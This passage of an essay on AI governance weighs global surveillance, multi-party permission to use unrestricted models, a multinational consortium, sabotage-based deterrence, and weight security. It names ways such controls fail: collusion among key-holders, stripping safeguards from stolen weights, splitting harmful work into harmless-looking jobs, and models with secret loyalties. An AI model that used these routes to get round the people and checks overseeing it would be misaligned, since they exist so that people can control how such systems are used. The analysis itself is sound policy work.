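He argues that the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is, the stronger the case for surveillance and global governance becomes. He does not say that the world should build this system, and he accepts that other considerations might outweigh the case for it. He acknowledges that these powers could help a despotic regime entrench itself, possibly worldwide, which would itself be a catastrophe. A government could build the system and leave it switched off until a dangerous invention appeared,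 but it would then be ready for a future tyrant to use.

Such a system would also have trouble telling would-be attackers from innocent people. Bostrom's figure of one person in a million who would destroy civilisation if they could amounts to about 8,000 people worldwide. If the system caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly suspected one innocent person in a thousand, it would miss 80 would-be attackers and flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every would-be attacker it caught. If officers ignored weak evidence, they would flag fewer innocent people but miss more attackers.

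The panopticon would also remove the ordinary protections against a coup. Coups fail when accomplices talk or soldiers agree among themselves to disobey. A system that could find any five people planning an attack could just as easily find five officers planning to refuse an order. Caplan feared a world government even without this technology. Herd is much less worried about concentrated power, but accepts that constant surveillance would concentrate it.

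Watching only the things an attacker needs, such as large data centres and orders for DNA, would be far less oppressive, because inspectors can count the chips in a building without reading anyone's messages. Such monitoring would be enough if a dangerous project always needed something rare, but Bostrom's argument is about cases where it doesn't.

### Sharing models that nobody can use alone

A less drastic arrangement would give many people models with their safeguards intact, but nobody, including the head of the company, could use the unrestricted versions alone. Forethought suggests limiting a single Western project to the main training and safety tests. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The rules could also stop the project from making money, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.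 If there were several projects, a central body could approve each attempt to train a much more capable model.

Suppose that using the unrestricted model takes permission from three of five people, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of joining a plot. The chance that at least three would join is just under 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one person had sole control. But if the chief executive chose all five for their loyalty, they might all join together. The five would have to come from different institutions, and the chief executive couldn't have the power to replace them.

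This arrangement would reduce attacks by customers and abuse by a single leader. The remaining risks would include theft, collusion among the people giving permission, and harmful work split into jobs that look harmless one at a time. Rivals could still copy some of a model's abilities by querying it. Companies that adapted the models would have to do so on the project's servers, because anyone with the weights could train the safeguards away.

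Outsiders would have to verify that no unrestricted copy existed elsewhere, that the logs recorded every use, and that nobody was diverting computing power to remove a model's safeguards. Forethought has seen no plan it considers nearly strong enough, and asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules. Such a project would find it harder to ignore competing companies, but each company would also need to keep its unrestricted models from any one person.

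### A few holders or one consortium

In the toy model described earlier, the best number of holders was usually small but greater than one. A few countries or companies might therefore hold the most capable AI and watch one another closely, while everyone else used safer versions. Terrorists would have fewer places to steal from than if hundreds held it, and no single holder could easily dominate the others.

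Each holder would need to know that the others were not secretly far ahead. Inspectors could look for large data centres and check how much computing power they used, but a better training method might leave no visible sign. Inspectors would learn more by looking inside the models, but they would also see secrets that they could take home. The holders would also have to trust each other enough to allow inspections without becoming so friendly that they joined forces against everyone else. The arrangement wouldn't prevent a government from repressing its own citizens, because the other holders might not mind.

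An international consortium would go further by having countries develop advanced AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a single secure facility with the exclusive right to build the most advanced systems. Its member states would support it and ban such work everywhere else. This should reduce races, limit the spread of dangerous AI and make it harder for one country to use the best AI against the others.

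Its members would have to agree on who controlled it. Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, gave votes in proportion to investment, and the American member began with about 61 per cent. A member with that share could win any simple majority vote alone. If decisions needed two thirds, it would need allies to pass a proposal but could still block one alone. Equal votes would be fairer, but the countries with the most chips would have less reason to join.

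The host country's soldiers could also seize the facility. Members could encrypt the model's weights and divide the keys among several countries, but running the model would still require a decrypted copy in the computers' memory, so the hardware would need protection too. Inspectors would have to verify that no one was training a rival system outside the facility and that no member was diverting the shared system for its own use. A consortium made up mostly of dictatorships might pass every inspection and still help its members suppress dissent.

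### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that rival states won't trust each other enough for a joint project. It describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and if necessary bombing the data centres. The paper argues that this is roughly the situation already, and that states can make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

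Deterrence between states does nothing to stop terrorists, so the strategy also includes nonproliferation. Governments would protect model weights from theft, require safeguards against malicious users, and track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material. A third part covers competitiveness, including reliable supplies of chips and drones. Together, the three parts address more of the problem than restricted access alone. Terrorists would find it harder to obtain dangerous AI, and a government trying to dominate the world would face opposition before it succeeded.

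The strategy offers much less protection within a country. A president could use AI to take over his own country without seeming to threaten other countries, and chip tracking and access controls would give him more power over domestic opponents. Customers of hosted models could still use them to commit fraud. Toner's objection that nonproliferation becomes more intrusive as costs fall also applies.

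States would have to verify how close a rival was to a decisive advantage, which is harder than detecting a missile. Let *D* be the loss a state expects if its rival succeeds, *S* the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation, and *q* the chance it gives the rival of succeeding. If sabotage always works, it looks worthwhile when

*q > S / D*.

If a state would lose a fiftieth as much by sabotaging a project as by leaving a dangerous one alone, a suspicion of just over 2 per cent is enough to justify sabotage. When sabotage would bring only small losses, the threat is more credible, but an attack on a harmless project is also more likely. If the losses would be large, states will make fewer such mistakes, but a determined rival may decide that they are bluffing. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as high under this kind of threat.

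### Measures that help under either structure

Forethought recommends looking for measures that help whether there is one AI project or several, such as better information security and protection against secret loyalties. Protecting model weights keeps them from terrorists no matter how many groups hold them. It can also protect citizens from a coup if the security rules stop an executive from taking a private copy.

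But weight security is also part of the conflict. It widens a leader's advantage because rivals can't steal what they need to catch up, and the secrecy that keeps out spies also leaves fewer employees who know enough to expose wrongdoing. Protection against the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies, which would give those agencies a role inside companies that might otherwise resist them. Strong security could also undermine the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because a project that nobody can penetrate is harder to sabotage without bombing it. Much of this depends on who makes the security rules. Auditors with guaranteed access and rules that bind the chief executive would remove some of the danger without making the weights easier to steal.

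Checking models for secret loyalties raises a smaller version of the same problem. Auditors work best with access to a model's training data and inner workings, which a spy would also want. A company can reduce the risk by having auditors work on its premises and take nothing away, but they then have to trust that the company is showing them the real model.

Defensive investment serves both purposes better, particularly in public health. Clean air and stockpiles of masks protect people from a pathogen whether a terrorist or a government releases it, and the masks don't help anyone stage a coup. But a government could misuse other health measures, for instance by using a contact-tracing system to find out who had met whom.

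Patched software protects a hospital from criminals, and an army's robots from a company head who wants to hack them. The conflict arises while defenders are still finding the flaws, because they build up a list of unfixed ones. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software that it had not yet reported to the maintainers, and most of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed. Such a list would be valuable to a spy agency, a thief, or anyone inside the company who wanted to break into other people's systems. Paying more people to write and install fixes would shorten the list without giving anyone new power over others.
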